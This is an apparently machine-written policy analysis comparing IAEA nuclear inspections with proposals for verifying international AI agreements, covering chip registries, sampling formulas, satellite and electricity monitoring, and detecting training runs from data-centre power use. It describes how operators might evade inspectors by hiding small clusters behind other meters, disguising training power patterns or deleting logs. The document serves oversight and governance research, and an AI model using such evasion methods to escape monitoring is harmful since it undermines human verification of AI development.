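Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and can evaluate the models, including by examining their source code. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules with fines. The rules give the Commission no express right to enter a developer's offices or data centres. National authorities have stronger powers over AI products sold in the EU, because the Act applies product rules from 2019 that allow unannounced on-site inspections, but these inspections would check products rather than look for hidden training runs.

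Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office proposed four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The office asks companies to be transparent and offers them help from Britain's AI Security Institute in evaluating their models, but its announcement does not mention rights of entry, notice periods or penalties. The government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

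The nuclear record suggests that voluntary checks are useful but unreliable. Iran voluntarily opened the Kalaye Electric workshop in 2003, which helped expose its enrichment work, but South Korea twice refused visits to its laser centre when it had no obligation to accept them.

### What the proposals borrow from the IAEA

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include "challenge inspections", in which inspectors demand entry to a suspicious place, much as the IAEA can use complementary access at an undeclared location.

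Von Knebel argues in *Case Study* that computing power is the closest thing AI has to nuclear material, because developers need a lot of it and large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Von Knebel suggests exempting small developers, just as the IAEA relaxes its checks for states with very little nuclear material. The case study also warns about targets, because the IAEA met 100% of its inspection goals in Iraq before 1991 and still missed the weapons programme. An AI inspectorate that measured its success by visits made or chips counted could make the same mistake.

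Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how inspectors might check a national stock of chips. Each state would declare its advanced AI chips by location and unique identifier. Inspectors would arrive at short notice, pick identifiers at random from the list, and ask the operator to produce those chips. They would also look for unlisted chips and signs of tampering.

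If *M* chips out of a declared stock of *N* are missing, the number inspectors must ask to see for a 90% chance of picking at least one missing chip is

*n* = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*) ≈ 2.3 × *N*/*M*.

Baker deliberately assumed a very large stock of 2.5 billion chips, of which 10,000 to 100,000 were missing. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. Koopmanschap and Barten put the actual number of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, for which the same calculation gives about 470 to 4,700 chips a year. By comparison, the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year.

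This method would detect when an operator had removed chips from a declared site, but it would miss chips that a state had never declared and prohibited training runs on chips that were still at their declared site.

More recent proposals therefore depend less on visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It treats inspections of suspect sites, cameras and IAEA-style checks of building designs as supplements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes making inspections easier by requiring states to gather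 their AI chips in declared facilities.

Opinions differ on how soon such inspections could start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, though labour-intensive. It also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers whose top level combines short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would leave trial inspections of data centres until a fifth phase and limit them to the largest clusters. It points out that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before governments settled on its model inspection agreement.

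### A list to check against

IAEA inspectors can check a site against the state's own declaration, but AI inspectors would start with a very incomplete list. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but have matched only 15% of the total to the facilities that house them. Compulsory declarations would fill many of these gaps.

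In some ways a list of chips would be easier to keep than a list of nuclear material. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, while uranium may be a powder or a gas that leaves residues in pipes. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. Chips that companies have already sold would be harder to list. The list would also have to grow if developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer chips.

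A more basic weakness is that a list of chips does not show what the chips are being used for. Uranium enriched to 90% is suspicious wherever inspectors find it, but a developer can switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to training a prohibited model within a day. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related objection that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from an AI system before they happen. This is a strong argument against expecting inspectors to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one against limits on the number of chips or the amount of computation, which are physical quantities.

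### Where leads would come from

Inspectors found processed uranium at undeclared sites in Iran because they already knew which sites to visit. Baker's 2023 paper concludes that tips from intelligence agencies appear "irreplaceable" to the IAEA's search for hidden facilities, and AI inspectors would probably need such tips too.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

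Electricity records could reveal some of the smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a cluster of 16 H100s would use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Power companies already look for hidden loads of this size. The British Columbia utility BC Hydro compared readings from about 9,000 devices to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and it eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

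An operator could hide a small cluster behind the meter of a larger business, where its electricity use would blend in. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips this way. But a large training run would need many such clusters, and inspectors would have to find only one. The table gives the number of random visits needed each year for a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. It measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they require.

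| Size of training run | Hidden 16-chip sites needed | Random visits needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 267 |

Random visits would work far better here than against a single hidden enrichment plant. Still, the scenario in the middle row would require nearly as many visits as the IAEA makes in a year, counting visits of all kinds, and about 18 times the number of complementary accesses it carried out in 2019.

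The figures also hold only if inspectors would recognise every hidden cluster they came across. If they missed half, they would need roughly twice as many visits. Parshall's method also relies on trustworthy electricity data. An American regulator could probably get such data about a private company, but a foreign government hiding its own project could withhold or falsify the records.

Employees are another possible source of information. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip cluster needs a technician about once a year, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice the cluster. Spreading a project over 131 sites makes each site less conspicuous but means more people know about the project.

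### Traces that outlast a clean-up

Training a model leaves nothing as durable as the uranium particles at Varamin. The table lists the traces inspectors might find instead and how long each would last. The durations are inferred from how the equipment works, not measured.

| Evidence | What it could show | How long it would probably last |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | How much computing power the site has | Until someone moves them |
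| Power and cooling equipment | That the building could support more chips than the operator declared | Months or years, unless the operator removes it |
| Pattern of power use | That a large training run is under way | Only during the run, unless someone records it |
| Utility's electricity records | When consumption rose and fell | As long as the utility keeps them |
| Operator's computer logs | What the chips were doing | Until someone deletes or alters them, possibly within minutes |
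| Tamper-evident logs on the chips | What the chips were doing, in less detail | As long as the chips store them and the protection holds |
| Stored model | That someone trained it, though perhaps not where | Indefinitely, but the operator can move it and delete the local copy |

Hardware is the closest equivalent to uranium dust as evidence, at least for a day or two. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would have 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and an operator would struggle to remove them all within 24 hours without anyone noticing. With several months to prepare, the operator could empty the hall. Its electrical supply might still look suspicious, but it would not prove that anyone had trained a model there.

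Digital evidence is much easier to destroy. A day's notice gives an operator time to delete files and start a permitted program on the same chips, and even two hours would probably be enough. Short notice would therefore help inspectors count AI equipment, but would help much less in finding out what it had been used for.

Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting AI training if they had installed recording equipment beforehand. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied how to detect training using a power meter outside the operator's control. During training, chips typically alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise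 failed at least 87% of the time over a day of observation, and in small-scale training it required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result.

Kimpson and colleagues did not test the method on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger a false detection. If the method works in practice, the recording would remain even if the operator deleted other records. Von Knebel draws the same lesson from the IAEA's cameras and automatic instruments, which keep working between visits. Some of this equipment would be easy to introduce. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that within two years inspectors could be monitoring what enters and leaves data centres.

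Late discovery would also be less useful for AI models than for nuclear material. When Syria's new government revealed the country's hidden uranium in 2026, inspectors could measure it and bring it under safeguards. A trained model is a set of files that can be copied, so inspectors who found one could not be sure they had found every copy.

### A body that draws conclusions

An AI agency could draw a conclusion about each state every year, as the IAEA does, but a year may be too long. Parshall cites a method for estimating the longest training run worth starting, since later runs with better chips and techniques would overtake a longer one. At current rates of progress, the limit is about four and a half months, slightly less than the IAEA typically took to evaluate an environmental sample in 2018. A treaty that slowed AI progress would give inspectors more time, and Parshall's two-year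 target assumes such a treaty.

The agency would also need to define a violation in advance. Von Knebel suggests that one possible test is whether a developer has used more computing power than it declared, and warns against relying on the UN Security Council for enforcement. The United States and China lead in AI, and each could veto Council action against itself.

Inspectors would also need access to valuable commercial secrets. Baker's 2023 paper describes how American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through soft covers that hid the warheads' design. AI inspectors would need something similar, such as a test that confirms how much computation took place without revealing the model. Baker considers developing such methods one of the main preparations for any AI treaty.

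### What an AI inspectorate could expect

The IAEA's figures give a rough idea of how many short-notice visits there might be. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. In 2018 the IAEA made about one complementary access visit for every five nuclear facilities in places with a clean finding. At that rate, AI inspectors would make about 70 to 265 visits a year, in addition to routine inspections. They would make more if they had many suspicious sites to check, or if many more data centres had been built since the estimate.

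Most visits would probably go to the few countries and companies with the most chips, just as nuclear visits are concentrated in a few states. Inspectors would mainly find errors like those governments described in Rockwood's survey: a server room missing from the site plan, chips moved without anyone updating the list, or undeclared old equipment. A serious discovery would more likely begin with a tip from an employee, a power company or an intelligence service. By publishing how many visits followed a tip, an AI agency could make visits that find no problems easier to interpret than the IAEA's.

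At the largest scale, AI could be easier to inspect than nuclear technology. An operator would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts of power to finish a run of 10²⁷ operations at a single hidden site within two years. Parshall counts around fifty industrial sites in the United States that could conceal such a load, mostly heavy industry such as refineries, steel mills and chemical works. Inspectors could visit all of them every year. The largest declared data centres are also few enough for inspectors to be stationed there permanently, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' plan to concentrate chips would make this more practical.

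Domestic inspections would avoid the biggest gap in the nuclear system, which is that a state can refuse an Additional Protocol. A company is bound by the law of the country where it operates, whether or not it agrees, although it could move its chips abroad. A government that wanted to train a prohibited model could still stay out of an international agreement.
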